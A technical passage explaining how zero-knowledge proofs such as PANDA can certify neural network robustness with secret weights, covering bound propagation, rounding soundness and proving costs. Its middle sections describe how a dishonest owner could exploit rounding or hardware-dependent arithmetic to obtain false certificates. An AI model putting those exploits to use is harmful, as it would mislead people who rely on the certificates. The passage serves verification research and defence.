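$$A'=A_+\,\mathrm{diag}(\overline a)+A_-\,\mathrm{diag}(\underline a),\qquad d'=d+A_+\overline b+A_-\underline b.$$

Here $\overline a$ and $\overline b$ are the slopes and constants of the upper lines, and $\underline a$ and $\underline b$ are those of the lower lines. Without the second equation, the owner could leave out the upper line's constant, 0.75. The limit would then drop from 0.75 to 0, which would pass because $u=0$ permits a tie.

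**Substitution** brings in the weights of the layer below, with $A'=A\,W^{(\ell)}$ and $d'=d+A\,b^{(\ell)}$. This step needs the large matrix products. Without it, the coefficients on the inputs would have no connection to the hidden layer's weights, so the owner could set all the coefficients to zero and claim a limit of $-1$.

**Concretization** turns a linear function of the input into a number. For the upper limit, the equation is

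$$U=A_+(x_0+\varepsilon\mathbf 1)+A_-(x_0-\varepsilon\mathbf 1)+d,$$

with a new sign split for the final $A$. The lower limit has the two corners exchanged. Here the public input $x_0$ and radius $\varepsilon$ enter the proof. An owner who could skip this equation might evaluate the linear function at $x_0$ itself, which gives $-1.25$. That number would establish only that A wins at the centre of the box.

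**The activation lines** must enclose the activation over the neuron's whole interval $[l,u]$. Otherwise the owner could use zero as the upper line for the second ReLU, as if B's score were always zero, and the limit would fall to $-0.75$. The condition must hold at infinitely many points, so it needs its own check.

Finally, the owner uses a range check to prove that $u-U\ge 0$ for every row of $C$. The other constraints show only that the owner computed a valid bound. The honestly computed limit of 0.75 satisfies them all but fails this check. With a scale of 4, $u-U$ would be $-3$, which is $p-3$ in the field and far outside the table.

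These constraints are of little use unless they refer to the same values. PANDA therefore uses one commitment for each value wherever it appears, or proves that two commitments contain equal values. Without this link, the owner could prove that $z_2$ lies in $[-1,3]$ and then prove its lines on $[-1,0]$, where zero works as an upper line. Both proofs would be valid, and the limit would be $-0.75$ again. The link also makes the owner use the same weights in every backward pass. Further constraints cover the rounding after each multiplication.

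The checker must also detect missing proofs. A network with four layers has 12 passes through an activation, counting upper and lower limits separately, and each pass needs its own proofs. Before testing anything, the checker works out the full list of required proofs from the public architecture. It rejects the submission if any item is missing, duplicated, extra, malformed or in the wrong place.

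### Lines around a ReLU

For ReLU, a few equations are enough. The owner proves that the upper line meets the curve at both ends of the interval, and that the lower line passes through the origin with slope 0 or 1:

$$\overline a\,l+\overline b=\sigma(l),\qquad \overline a\,u+\overline b=\sigma(u),\qquad \underline a(\underline a-1)=0,\qquad \underline b=0.$$

In the two-neuron example, both intervals are $[-1,3]$ and the upper line is $0.75z+0.75$. This line matches ReLU at both endpoints, giving 0 at $z=-1$ and 3 at $z=3$. The lower line $z$ has slope 1 and no constant, so all four equations hold.

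ReLU is convex, so a line segment joining two points on its graph never falls below the graph. The lower line is valid on every interval because ReLU is never below 0 or $z$.

The same equations cover neurons whose input cannot change sign. If the input range is $[1,3]$, they force the upper line to be $z$, and if it is $[-3,-1]$, they force the line to be zero. Both match ReLU exactly. The proof has the same form for every neuron, so the checker does not learn which neurons are always on or always off.

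Requiring the upper line to equal the curve at both ends is stricter than necessary, because a line that lies above the curve at both ends also lies above it in between. A check that accepted such lines would allow them to be rounded upwards. This would help on an interval such as $[-1,2]$, where the slope is $\tfrac23$, which cannot be written exactly as a finite decimal or binary number.

### Lines around an S-shaped curve

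Sigmoid and tanh bend in both directions, so a line can lie above the curve at both ends of an interval and still cut through it in the middle. A valid bound must hold at every point in the interval, which gives infinitely many inequalities. Zhong and colleagues reduce these to conditions at four points for smooth, increasing, bounded functions that are steepest at zero and get steadily flatter on either side.

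For an upper line $h(z)=\overline a z+\overline b$, the gap $h(z)-\sigma(z)$ must be nonnegative everywhere in $[l,u]$. A smooth function on an interval is lowest either at an endpoint or where its slope is zero. The gap's slope is zero where the curve and the line have the same slope, $\sigma'(z)=\overline a$. An S-shaped curve has each positive slope below its maximum at exactly two points, one on each side of zero. If these tangency points are $z_1\le 0\le z_2$, the gap can be lowest only at $l$, $u$, $z_1$ or $z_2$.

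A tangency point outside the interval doesn't matter, and a valid line may well lie below the curve there. But skipping such points openly would leak information about $l$ and $u$, so PANDA uses the same four conditions for every neuron:

$$h(l)\ge\sigma(l),\qquad h(u)\ge\sigma(u),\qquad h(z_1)\ge\sigma(z_1),$$

$$(u-z_2)\,\bigl(h(z_2)-\sigma(z_2)\bigr)\ge 0.$$

With the product, the prover does not have to reveal whether $z_2$ is in the interval. If $z_2$ is left of $u$, the first factor is positive, so the gap at $z_2$ cannot be negative. If $z_2$ equals $u$, the condition at the end of the interval already covers it. If $z_2$ is right of $u$, the gap there is irrelevant. The gap is therefore at least zero wherever it could be lowest in the interval, so the line is valid on the whole interval.

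An honest owner also needs to know that CROWN's lines will pass. Some of them touch the curve at $z_2$, which makes the product zero. The others join the two ends of the curve, and for these $z_2$ is at or beyond $u$. The curve is steeper than the line from $u$ to $z_2$, so at $z_2$ it is on or above the line. Neither factor is then positive, so the product is not negative. Zhong and colleagues prove that the condition at $z_1$ also holds for all of CROWN's upper lines.

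For tanh on $[-1.5,\,0.2]$, CROWN uses the line through the two ends of the curve. Its slope is $(0.197+0.905)/1.7\approx 0.649$. Tanh has this slope at about $-0.682$ and $0.682$, so the four points are:

| Point | Line | tanh | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l=-1.5$ | $-0.905$ | $-0.905$ | $0$ |
| $z_1=-0.682$ | $-0.375$ | $-0.593$ | $0.218$ |
| $u=0.2$ | $0.197$ | $0.197$ | $0$ |
| $z_2=0.682$ | $0.510$ | $0.593$ | $-0.083$ |

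The line is below tanh at $z_2$, but $z_2$ is outside the interval. The product is $(0.2-0.682)\cdot(-0.083)\approx +0.040$, so the checker accepts the line without learning where $z_2$ is.

On the wider interval $[-1.5,\,1.5]$, the line through the two ends has slope 0.603 and is invalid. The right tangency point moves inside the interval, to 0.741, where the gap is $-0.183$. The product is about $-0.139$, so the proof fails. CROWN would use a line that starts at the left end and touches the curve at about 0.632.

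The proof must also establish that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two tangency points. The owner looks up the slope of the curve at both points and proves that it equals $\overline a$ and that $z_1\le 0$ and $z_2\ge 0$. Without the sign conditions, the owner of the invalid line on $[-1.5,\,1.5]$ could submit $-0.741$ as both tangency points. The line lies above the curve there, so every remaining condition would hold, and the point where the line falls below the curve would go unchecked.

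Lower lines need the mirror image of these conditions, with the product at the left tangency point:

$$(z_1-l)\,\bigl(\sigma(z_1)-h(z_1)\bigr)\ge 0.$$

Each line takes 12 lookups: four values of the curve, two slopes, two signs and four inequalities. A neuron has two lines, so it takes 24 lookups, however wide its interval is. For sigmoid and tanh, the owner can skip some of these lookups because $z_1=-z_2$, so checking the slope at one point also checks it at the other.

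The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the checker can reject a valid line. If the owner raised the accepted line on $[-1.5,\,0.2]$ by 0.1, it would still lie above tanh throughout the interval. But it would also lie above tanh at $z_2$, making the product about $-0.008$, so the checker would reject it. This never affects the lines CROWN chooses by itself, but an owner who tunes the lines for a tighter bound or raises one to allow for rounding would have to stay within the conditions.

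The check does not cover every activation function. GELU, which is common in language models, dips below zero and then rises without limit, so it would need different conditions.

The table of slopes can also take up too much memory. Zhong and colleagues show how to replace it with more lookups in the table for $\sigma$. On the left half of the curve, where the slope is increasing, the owner finds a point $z_0$ with

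$$\frac{\sigma(z_0)-\sigma(z_0-\delta)}{\delta}\;\le\;\overline a\;\le\;\frac{\sigma(z_0+\delta)-\sigma(z_0)}{\delta}.$$

The average slope is too low just before $z_0$ and too high just after it, so the tangency point lies within $\delta$ of $z_0$. On the right half, the inequalities are reversed. The method can fail close to zero, where the slope switches from increasing to decreasing, so the owner needs a smaller $\delta$ there or has to keep the table. The method also gives only an approximate tangency point, while the four-point argument needs the line to satisfy its conditions at the exact point.

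## Rounding error and what the proof then guarantees

The argument that CROWN's bounds are valid assumes exact real numbers. PANDA's constraints apply to integers, and most networks run on floating-point numbers. A robustness claim therefore involves four different objects:

- the trained network in real arithmetic, which is the function that CROWN's theory describes
- the floating-point network, which a processor computes with a small rounding error after each operation
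- the quantized network, whose weights are the scaled integers that the owner commits to
- the quantized certifier, which carries out CROWN's steps in scaled integers and is the only one of the four that the proof covers

To get from an accepted proof to the network that runs, the checker needs an extra condition at every step:

| Conclusion | Follows from | Provided that |
|---|---|---|
| The quantized certifier accepted the committed weights | The checker accepted the proof | The proof system is sound |
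| The quantized network is robust in exact arithmetic | The quantized certifier accepted | The certifier's rounding never makes a bound too favourable |
| The trained network is robust in real arithmetic | The quantized network is robust | The lead exceeds any change caused by rounding the weights |
| The floating-point network is robust | The trained network is robust | The lead also exceeds the hardware's rounding error |

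Rounding the weights can change the result of a robustness check. Suppose class A always scores 1 and class B scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.34x)$, with $x$ between 0 and 3. B wins at $x=3$, where it scores 1.02. Quantizing with a scale of 10 rounds the weight to 0.3, so B never scores more than 0.9. The quantized network is therefore robust even though the trained network is not.

A large enough lead solves this. If A's lead in two versions of a network never differs by more than $\eta$ in the box, and the lead is proved to be above $\eta$ in one version, then A also leads in the other. The owner can prove a lead of $\eta$ by setting $u=-\eta$ in the public claim instead of $u=0$. The checker can't just choose a small $\eta$ that looks safe, because the size of the errors depends on the weights. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 multiplies both the lead and any errors from the earlier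 layers by 1,000. The owner would have to prove that $\eta$ bounds the difference for the committed weights.

### Scaled integers and the remainder check

PANDA represents a number $x$ by an integer $q_x\approx S_x\,x$, where $S_x$ is a scaling factor. The entries of a matrix usually share one factor. The owner can add two numbers only when their scaling factors are the same, and multiplying two numbers also multiplies their factors. For example, $0.75\times0.34$ with scaling factors of 100 becomes $75\times34=2550$ with a scaling factor of 10,000.

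Without rescaling, the integers would grow with every layer and soon become too large for the lookup tables. A table of all 14-bit values has 16,384 entries, but a table for the 28-bit product of two such values would have about 268 million. PANDA therefore rescales to a new factor $S_z$ by computing

$$q_z=\left\lfloor \frac{S_z\,q_x}{S_x}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. To prove this step, the owner commits to the remainder $r$ and shows that

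$$S_z\,q_x=S_x\,q_z+r,\qquad 0\le r<S_x.$$

Rescaling 0.75 from a scale of 100 to a scale of 10 gives $750=100\cdot7+50$, so the new integer is 7 and the remainder $r$ is 50. The range check on $r$ makes this the only possible answer. Without it, the owner could claim that 0.75 rounds to 0, with a remainder of 750.

The rule also rounds negative numbers down, so $-0.75$ becomes $-0.8$. The checker can be certain that the owner followed this rule, but the rule can round a bound in the wrong direction.

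### How a correct rounding can break a certificate

Suppose A always scores 2.9 and B scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z$ is the input and runs from $-1$ to 3. A's margin is $2.9-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Its true minimum is $-0.1$, at $z=3$, so the network is not robust. The exact upper line for the ReLU is $0.75z+0.75$, and it gives the correct minimum. With one decimal place, the owner has to round the line:

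| Upper line | Value at $z=3$ | Bound on A's margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75z+0.75$ | 3.0 | $-0.1$ | Refused |
| $0.7z+0.7$, rounded down | 2.8 | $0.1$ | Certified, wrongly |
| $0.8z+0.8$, rounded up | 3.2 | $-0.3$ | Refused |

PANDA's check on ReLU lines would reject $0.7z+0.7$, because the line does not meet the curve at $z=3$. But the same error can enter one step later. Suppose the owner keeps the exact line at a scale of 100, so that it passes the check, and then rescales the backward pass to a scale of 10. PANDA bounds B's lead from above, and the exact bound is

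$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-2.9\;\le\;0.75z-2.15.$$

Rounding both numbers down gives $0.7z-2.2$, which is $-0.1$ at $z=3$. The certifier therefore computes that B always trails by at least 0.1, although B wins by 3 to 2.9 at $z=3$. Both remainders are 50, well inside the permitted range, so every rescaling proof is valid.

The rounding steps in PANDA's tests are much smaller than 0.1, but far more values are rounded. If rounding changes each of 1,024 coefficients by up to $1/16{,}384$, and the coefficients multiply values between 0 and 1, the total error can reach about 0.06. Because the rule always rounds down, these errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Song and colleagues warn that the backward recursion then amplifies numerical errors and can flip the sign of a bound near zero. An owner who chooses the weights could also look for weights that maximize these errors.

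### Rounding outward

The remedy is to round every upper limit up and every lower limit down. A coefficient needs more care because it may multiply a negative number. If rounding changes a slope from $a$ to $a'$, the upper line stays valid if its constant rises by at least

$$\max_{z\in[l,u]}\,(a-a')\,z,$$

which the owner can find by checking the two ends of the interval. For $a'=0.8$ on $[-1,3]$, the constant must rise by 0.05, which gives $0.8z+0.8$. For $a'=0.7$ it must rise by 0.15, which gives $0.7z+0.9$.

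Outward rounding prevents the certifier from certifying some robust networks. If A scores 3.1 instead of 2.9, its true minimum margin is 0.1, so the network is robust. But the line $0.8z+0.8$ gives a bound of $-0.1$, and the certifier returns "unknown". The line $0.7z+0.9$ gives a bound of 0.1, which is enough to certify the network. The owner can search outside the proof for the best rounding. PANDA would accept either line only if its check also allowed lines above the ReLU curve at the ends of the interval.

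Sigmoid and tanh introduce two more errors, because PANDA reads their values from tables. A table holds rounded values of the curve, so a sound version would need one table rounded up for upper lines and another rounded down for lower lines. The tables also contain only certain points, so the owner can usually find a tangency point only to within some distance $\delta$. This error matters less, because the gap between line and curve is nearly constant near a tangency point. For tanh, the gap changes by at most $0.39\,\delta^2$, which is less than $4\times10^{-7}$ for $\delta=0.001$, so a small extra allowance would cover it.

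According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban, the system that proves zonotope certificates, already handles rounding rigorously, with a fixed-point interval analysis that provably preserves soundness. In the example with 2.9, such an analysis puts both the slope and the constant in $[0.7,\,0.8]$, so the line's value at $z=3$ lies in $[2.8,\,3.2]$ and A's margin lies between $-0.3$ and $0.1$. A sound certifier uses the lower figure and therefore does not certify robustness. Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting Azkaban's analysis to PANDA.

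### What PANDA's tests show about rounding

Zhong and colleagues have no such guarantee for PANDA, so they measured the effect of rounding instead. For 21 networks, they reported the difference between PANDA's output bounds and those of ordinary CROWN, which they call drift. It was below 3 per cent for 19 of them. The largest tanh network had a drift of 6.33 per cent, while the ReLU network of the same size had $-0.01$ per cent. The small network from FairProof's tests used 8-bit integers, while the others used 14 bits. Its drift was $-12.60$ per cent, which contradicts Zhong and colleagues' statement that drift stays within single-digit percentages. They expect higher precision to reduce drift.

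The tests included only inputs that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA certified all of them too. This is good evidence that rounding loses few certificates, but almost no evidence about whether it produces false ones. For the medical, bot-detection and lunar-lander models, the tests left out the 225 of 300 inputs that CROWN failed to certify. Running the quantized certifier on those inputs would be an easy way to look for false certificates. Finding none would not rule them out, since a dishonest owner would choose weights that behave much worse than those of ordinary networks.

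An accepted proof shows that the committed integers satisfy PANDA's constraints. The checker can conclude that even the quantized network is robust only if those constraints are numerically sound, which Zhong and colleagues acknowledge they "have not established".

### Certified networks that fail in floating point

Certifiers had trouble with rounding long before anyone put them inside a zero-knowledge proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that MIPVerify had certified. MIPVerify is a complete certifier, meaning that in theory it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The attack had three steps:

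1. Darken an ordinary image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the certified box where the correct class has almost its smallest lead.
3. Change the pixels there at random, by about $2\times10^{-7}$ at a time, until the running network gives a different answer.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs, with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. They found a counterexample inside the certified box in 82 of 320 cases. These included 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and eight of the 64 that used plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor.

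CROWN withstood this attack because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so it never certified an input with such a tiny lead. The looser bounds did not help when Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves. They built a network in which class A always scores $10^{-7}$ and class B's score comes from a neuron that, in exact arithmetic, never quite switches on. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors switched the neuron on, and class B won under all five methods. A few extra layers could scale up the scores and hide the suspicious constant.

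A checker who can see the weights might still notice something odd about such a network. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner chooses the weights and nobody else can inspect them, so the checker has to assume the worst case.

Similar attacks work on other certifiers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete certifier computes. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found counterexamples within certified distances for linear models and for one network certified with $\beta$-CROWN. It proposes interval arithmetic with outward rounding as a defence.

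A certifier that makes no rounding errors can still produce a misleading certificate if it analyses the network in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ equals 0, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Adding the same numbers in a different order, $(10^8-10^8)+1$, gives 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so a neuron that computes such a sum can output 0 on one device and 1 on another. A malicious owner can use this difference to make the network swap its classes on only one type of hardware. The certificate is still correct for the network in exact arithmetic, and tests on other hardware do not detect the swap.

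Newer hardware makes rounding error worse by using lower-precision numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that some accelerators use 16-bit or even 8-bit floating point. It reports that a few researchers now write the network as a program, usually in C, and analyse that program instead of the mathematical function.

### Proving the network that actually runs

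Certifying a slightly larger box than necessary does not solve the problem. Jia and Rinard point out that an unsound certifier gives no guarantee at any radius, and that an owner can scale the network so that the errors exceed any fixed allowance. The certifier has to account for the device's arithmetic unless the device uses the same arithmetic as the certifier.

The owner needs a limit on the errors in the device's arithmetic. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking outsourced computations, sets such limits separately for each type of operation, using both theoretical error bounds and tighter measured thresholds. The measured thresholds work well for settling disputes about ordinary outputs, but they don't provide the worst-case guarantee that a robustness certificate needs.

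The owner could also use floating-point numbers in the proof. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, a system that does this for inference in 64-bit floating point. For each activation, the owner computes the value in ordinary software and commits to it. The proof then shows that the relative difference between this value and a simple polynomial approximation is very small. The polynomial's coefficients come from a public table, which needs only 70 entries for GELU. An activation takes a few thousand constraints, up to 1,000 times fewer than with earlier methods at the same precision. Proving and checking still take longer than with scaled integers.

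ZIP proves single outputs, so it does not replace PANDA. A CROWN run takes far more arithmetic than an inference, and nobody appears to have proved such a run in floating point. Even at higher precision, the bounds would be sound only if they were rounded outward and included an allowance for the small difference that ZIP's check permits. These errors are small enough that the owner would probably lose very few certificates.

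Running the quantized network itself is probably the most practical solution at present. Jia and Rinard describe how to make different devices agree on its results. If all weights and activations are multiples of 0.1, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the hardware's error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact sum, regardless of the order of the additions.

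The device must then round each activation back to a multiple of 0.1, and the certificate has to cover this step too. If the device always rounds down, each activation falls below its exact value by less than 0.1. CROWN can allow for this by lowering the constant of every lower line by 0.1 and leaving the upper lines unchanged. Combined with outward rounding in the certifier, this would give the checker a guarantee about the network the device actually runs. The owner would have to accept looser bounds and any accuracy lost to quantization.

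## How large a network can be certified

Two things limit how large a network an owner can certify without revealing it. The first is the time and memory that proving takes, which grow with the network, though proving now takes only minutes for feed-forward networks with a few million weights. The second is that the certifier's bounds must be tight enough to settle whether the network is robust, and faster proving doesn't tighten them. Loose bounds are the harder limit, especially for transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

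### How long PANDA's proofs take

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on 21 networks, running each job on one processor core with up to 72 GiB of memory. For every network except FairProof's, they ran CROWN on 100 test inputs, then PANDA on those that CROWN certified. Seventeen of the networks classify 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST. For these, all 100 inputs were images the network classified correctly.

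The largest networks have three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million weights. With ReLU, generating a proof took 226 seconds on average, and checking it took 9.6 seconds. The proof was 17 megabytes. Running CROWN alone on the same network takes 0.44 seconds, so keeping the weights secret makes the owner's work about 500 times longer. Checking the proof also takes about 20 times longer than running CROWN, so a checker with access to the weights would do better to run CROWN directly. Sigmoid and tanh networks of the same size took 327 and 334 seconds, and their proofs were almost twice as large.

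A real deployment would need the random masks that the prototype omits. Zhong and colleagues estimate that these would multiply proving time by a small constant factor.

Zhong and colleagues also compared PANDA with FairProof, which enumerates linear regions. They rewrote the code for the part of the proof that the owner prepares in advance, because FairProof's developers never released it, and checked their version against a published example. On FairProof's own test network, with hidden layers of eight and two neurons, PANDA took 34.9 seconds and FairProof took 66.0. FairProof's proof was much smaller and faster to check, at 19 kilobytes and 0.02 seconds, compared with 4 megabytes and 1.2 seconds for PANDA's.

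FairProof completed no proofs on the smallest MNIST network, which has one hidden layer of 20 neurons. The work done before any queries took 32 minutes. Of the five queries, four ran for more than an hour without finishing and one exceeded 512 GiB of memory. PANDA took 23 seconds per proof on that network, although it only confirms a given radius instead of finding one.

### Where the time goes

PANDA has to prove the sign of every coefficient in CROWN's backward passes. For the largest networks, the number of coefficients in one bound direction (upper or lower) is:

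| Backward pass from | Coefficients on hidden neurons | Coefficients on the input |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | none | $1{,}024\times784$ |
| Second hidden layer | $1{,}024\times1{,}024$ | $1{,}024\times784$ |
| Third hidden layer | $2\times1{,}024\times1{,}024$ | $1{,}024\times784$ |

The total is about 5.6 million coefficients, and the output layer adds fewer than 35,000. Each coefficient needs two lookups in each of two directions, so a single certificate needs about 22 million lookups for signs, in addition to the rounding checks.

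Lookups take up most of the proving time, between 62 and 98 per cent in the six networks for which Zhong and colleagues give a breakdown. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the average proof took 107 seconds: 66 for lookups, 16 for commitments, 9 for proofs of matrix products, and the rest for ordinary computation, including CROWN.

However, the number of lookups explains only part of this. A network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons has about one eightieth as many signs to prove, yet its lookups still took 44 seconds. Similarly, replacing ReLU with sigmoid added roughly 30 to 35 seconds per hidden layer, whether the layer had 20 neurons or 1,024. Each lookup proof evidently has a large fixed overhead, probably because it has to process the whole public table however few values the owner looks up.

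A rough rule fits the ReLU measurements to within 8 per cent. Proving takes about 7 seconds for each matrix of coefficients in one direction, plus 25 seconds for every million entries in those matrices. Here the number of layers includes the output layer:

| Layers and width | Matrices | Entries (millions) | Rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons | 3 | 0.02 | 21 s | 23 s |
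| 3 layers, 20 neurons | 6 | 0.03 | 43 s | 43 s |
| 2 layers, 1,024 neurons | 3 | 0.80 | 41 s | 42 s |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons | 6 | 2.65 | 108 s | 102 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons | 10 | 5.55 | 209 s | 226 s |

### Why depth takes longer to prove than width

For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the backward passes produce about $m^2n^2/2$ matrix entries in each direction, or $m/2$ times the number of weights. Doubling either the width or the depth quadruples the entries, although doubling the depth only doubles the weights. By the rough rule, a four-layer network with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer and 10 million weights would take about 8 minutes to prove. An eight-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer has only 7 million weights but would take about 16 minutes.

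The rule is not reliable far beyond the networks it comes from, but it gives a rough idea of how much work much larger ones would take. A feed-forward network with 61 layers of 4,096 neurons has about a billion weights. Its backward passes would have 30 billion entries in each direction, and proving them would take one core about nine days. At 32 bytes each, the entries for one direction would take up nearly a terabyte, so the owner would have to process them in pieces.

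These figures leave out the ordinary matrix multiplications, which take about $m^2n^3$ steps. This grows faster with width than the proof does, so in a wide enough network the multiplications would take longer than the cryptography. The owner doesn't have to prove each step of them, though, so they can run on graphics processors.

### How much faster proofs could get

The fixed time spent on lookups looks easiest to reduce. PANDA makes separate lookup proofs for each matrix, although many of these proofs use the same table. Combining them would let the owner process that table only once. By the rough rule, fixed time accounts for about 70 of the 226 seconds for the largest ReLU network.

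An owner certifying many inputs can also reuse work. The first matrix in every backward pass is the layer's weights, which are the same for both directions and every input. In the largest networks, these matrices hold 2.9 million of the 5.6 million coefficients in each direction. The owner could prove the signs of these weights once, against the original commitment, and skip about half of the sign checks in every later proof.

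Running separate proofs in parallel on 64 cores would cut the time for a 300-input test from 19 hours to about 18 minutes. Memory might then be the obstacle, because 64 proofs using the full 72 GiB each would need about 4.6 terabytes. Most of the work within a single proof is independent additions and multiplications, which suit graphics processors, but Zhong and colleagues report no tests on such hardware.

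Some range checks are redundant. Software that turns a network into arithmetic constraints usually treats each operation separately and gives it every range check it might need. Often a later check already implies an earlier one. For example, if one layer's output must lie between 0 and 1,000, and the next layer requires the same value to lie between 0 and 500, the first check is unnecessary. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds and removes such checks, described in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*.

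Removing checks is risky because two of them can each be redundant only as long as the other stays. If $x+y=10$, checking that $x$ lies between 0 and 10 guarantees the same for $y$, and vice versa. But if both checks are removed, a dishonest owner could choose $x=1{,}000$ and $y=-990$. The tool therefore records which constraints each conclusion depends on, and removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it.

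On average, the tool removed 25.5 per cent of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4 per cent. In the best cases it removed 48.7 per cent and cut the time by 72.8 per cent. Existing optimizers removed at most 0.4 per cent of constraints on the same tasks. Xue and colleagues measured proofs of inference, so the savings for a certifier could be quite different. In PANDA, the second sign lookup for each coefficient is an obvious candidate for removal.

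The checker could benefit more from a different proof system. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes one for any sequence of $M$ operations on $n\times n$ matrices. Proving takes time proportional to $Mn^2$, while the proof's size and the checking time grow only with the logarithm of $Mn$. CROWN's backward passes consist mostly of such matrix operations, and the number of operations grows as $m^2$. The owner's work would still grow as $m^2n^2$, but the checker would no longer have to download a proof of many megabytes for a large network.

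### Why bounds loosen with depth

For the largest MNIST networks, CROWN certified between 97 and 100 of the 100 images. For the far smaller medical, lunar-lander and bot-detection models, it certified only 54, 18 and 3 inputs, respectively. The bot detector has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The number of weights is therefore a poor predictor of whether CROWN will succeed. Success also depends on the size of the box, the training, and the distance from each input to the nearest class boundary.

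For a given network and box, though, extra layers usually make the bounds looser. The two lines around a ReLU leave a gap wherever the neuron's input can have either sign. At zero, the upper line lies above the curve by

$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l},$$

so an interval twice as wide has a gap twice as large. This gap widens the intervals in the next layer, and wider intervals have larger gaps in turn. They are also more likely to include zero, which leaves more neurons with an undecided sign.

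A network that does nothing shows how fast this can go. For any number $x$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x,$$

so a hidden layer with two neurons can pass $x$ on unchanged. Suppose $x$ lies between $-r$ and $r$. CROWN puts the upper line $0.5x+0.5r$ above the first ReLU and the lower line $-x$ below the second, so its upper bound on the output is

$$0.5x+0.5r+x=1.5x+0.5r\le 2r.$$

The true maximum is $r$. The lower bound is wrong by the same amount, so the computed interval is twice as wide as the true one. The width doubles with each further layer, so after ten layers CROWN's interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true one, even though the network outputs its input unchanged.

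In this example, the owner can tighten the bounds by giving every lower line slope 0 instead of 1, which PANDA's constraints also permit. The upper bound then stays at $r$ however many layers there are. Bounds on trained networks are harder to tighten because each neuron affects many later ones, so a slope that tightens one bound may loosen another. Some gaps also remain whatever slopes are chosen, and only branch and bound can remove them.

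### Training a network that is easy to certify

The owner can also train the network to be easier to certify, instead of improving the certifier. In certified training, each step computes bounds over a box around a training example and adds a penalty if the bounds do not prove the right answer. Training then adjusts the weights in ways that tighten the bounds, for example by moving a neuron's interval entirely to one side of zero. This usually lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs. The zero-knowledge proof stays the same, because PANDA's constraints do not depend on how the owner trained the network.

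Another approach is to train the network so that certificates from matrix norms become useful. The product of the norms is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most its output can change for each unit the input moves. A score gap $f(x_0)$ with constant $L$ keeps its sign within distance $|f(x_0)|/L$ of $x_0$. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, a network with a known constant can be certified at any input by running it once. The difficulty is finding a constant small enough to be useful.

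Training has a large effect on a network's Lipschitz bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two small image classifiers that both reached about 45 per cent accuracy. The one trained normally had a bound of 7,618.8. The other, whose training limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector, had a bound of 15.2. At equal score gaps, the second classifier's certified radius would be about 500 times larger. It also kept more of its accuracy under actual attacks.

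*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extends this idea to the largest certifiable networks, image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. It uses orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. Multiplying their norms therefore doesn't loosen the bound, whereas the product of the layers' norms is a poor bound for ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the share of images both classified correctly and certified at radius 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher than for earlier networks of this kind.

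Radius 1 is a smaller guarantee than it may seem, because the radius is a Euclidean distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, the certificate covers changing one value from 0 to 1, or changing every value by about $1/388$, which is two thirds of one step in 8-bit colour.

Orthogonal matrices would also simplify a zero-knowledge proof of the norms, since the owner would only have to prove once that each matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top W=I$, with an allowance for rounding. Each input would then need a proof of just one pass through the network, so a billion-parameter classifier could be easier to certify in secret than a much smaller network trained without certification in mind. An owner who already has a finished network would have to train a new one to benefit.

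### What attention and normalization add

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a vector called an embedding. Its attention layers let the tokens influence each other. For every pair of tokens, the layer multiplies a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other to get a score. The softmax function turns one token's scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$ into weights that add up to 1,

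$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1}+\dots+e^{s_K}},$$

and the layer uses these weights to average "value" vectors from all the tokens.

Bound propagation has trouble with this because the layer multiplies two uncertain numbers. In a feed-forward layer, the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input. If $x$ lies in $[x_L,x_U]$ and $y$ in $[y_L,y_U]$, then $(x-x_L)(y_U-y)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear upper bound:

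$$xy\;\le\;y_U\,x+x_L\,y-x_L\,y_U.$$

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives a second bound. In the middle of the box, both bounds exceed the true product by a quarter of the box's area. Doubling the width of both intervals therefore quadruples the gap, whereas a ReLU's gap only doubles. Each attention score is also a sum of many such products.

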